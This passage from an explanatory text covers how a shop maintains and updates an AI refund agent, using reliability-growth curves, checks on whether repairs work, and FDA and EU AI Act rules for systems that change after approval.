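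The old version needs some maintenance to stay ready to take over. If the shop has cut its deadline to 14 days since it saved that version, rolling back would restore the 30-day rule. The engineers should keep the old version's instructions and tool connections up to date and rerun the sentinel cases on it whenever either changes.

### Telling whether repairs are working

Engineers call a fall in the failure rate as repairs accumulate reliability growth. In the 1960s J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that the total number of failures in several kinds of machinery followed a simple curve:

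total failures = k × nᵇ

Here n is the amount of work and k sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if b is 1, falls if b is below 1, and rises if b is above 1.

Suppose the payment check blocks 40 improper refunds in the agent's first 100,000 claims and 20 in the next 100,000. The total has grown by a factor of 1.5 while the work has doubled, so

b = ln 1.5 / ln 2 = 0.58

If the trend continues, the shop should expect about 16 blocked refunds in the next 100,000 claims. The fall from 40 to 20 would be hard to explain by chance if the failures were independent, but the evidence is much weaker if they come in clusters that double the variance.

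A repair can also look effective when it did nothing. At a 5% error rate, the auditors should find about 150 mistakes among 3,000 decisions each month, but chance will often move the count by 12 or more. If the shop retrains only after months with more than 165 mistakes, the following month will usually look better even if retraining did nothing. The engineers can compare the two versions on the same claims by leaving the old one running in the background for a few weeks after the release.

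Even a real fall in failures may be temporary or incomplete. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which an image classifier's accuracy could drop and then recover as researchers retrained it to resist attacks, so one measurement after a repair may be misleading. An update can also damage earlier abilities, so the shop should count all failures after a repair, including those unrelated to the fault it meant to fix.

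### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators normally expect an approved medical device to stay the same, and a significant change may need a new review. This is awkward for systems that need regular retraining, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA had listed 1,016 AI-enabled devices by March 2025, according to Guan and colleagues.

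Congress put these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance, which is not binding, recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

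If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may still need review.

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a similar provision. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

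Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any loops that remain. A bank that retrained a credit model only on customers the model had accepted would have to address the lack of evidence about applicants the model had rejected.

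Under Article 72, monitoring after sale must follow a written plan and check that the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, it must also cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. These duties, like the duty to report serious incidents, should start to matter in practice in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Advance approval makes repairs cheaper and therefore quicker. If every update in the phone-accessories example needed a new approval costing $100,000, C would rise to $109,000. The best interval between updates would grow from 30 days to 104, so customers would use an outdated system for much longer. A plan also requires the developer to choose its tests before it sees the results, when it has less reason to set a convenient standard.

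The main risk is that the regulator approves a procedure without seeing what it will produce. A plan that lets each version be one percentage point less accurate than the last would permit a loss of ten points over ten updates. Comparing every version with the one originally approved would prevent this. Reusing the same test cases is also a problem, because developers may gradually fit the system to them, and the cases become less like current use. A plan also can't provide for changes in the world that its writers didn't foresee.

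The refund agent needs no regulator's approval, but the shop could still write a plan. The plan might let the engineers retrain the agent once a month on audited claims and release a new version if it makes no more mistakes than the original on a fresh set of cases. They would need the owner's approval to raise the $200 limit or to train the agent's decisions on customer ratings again.
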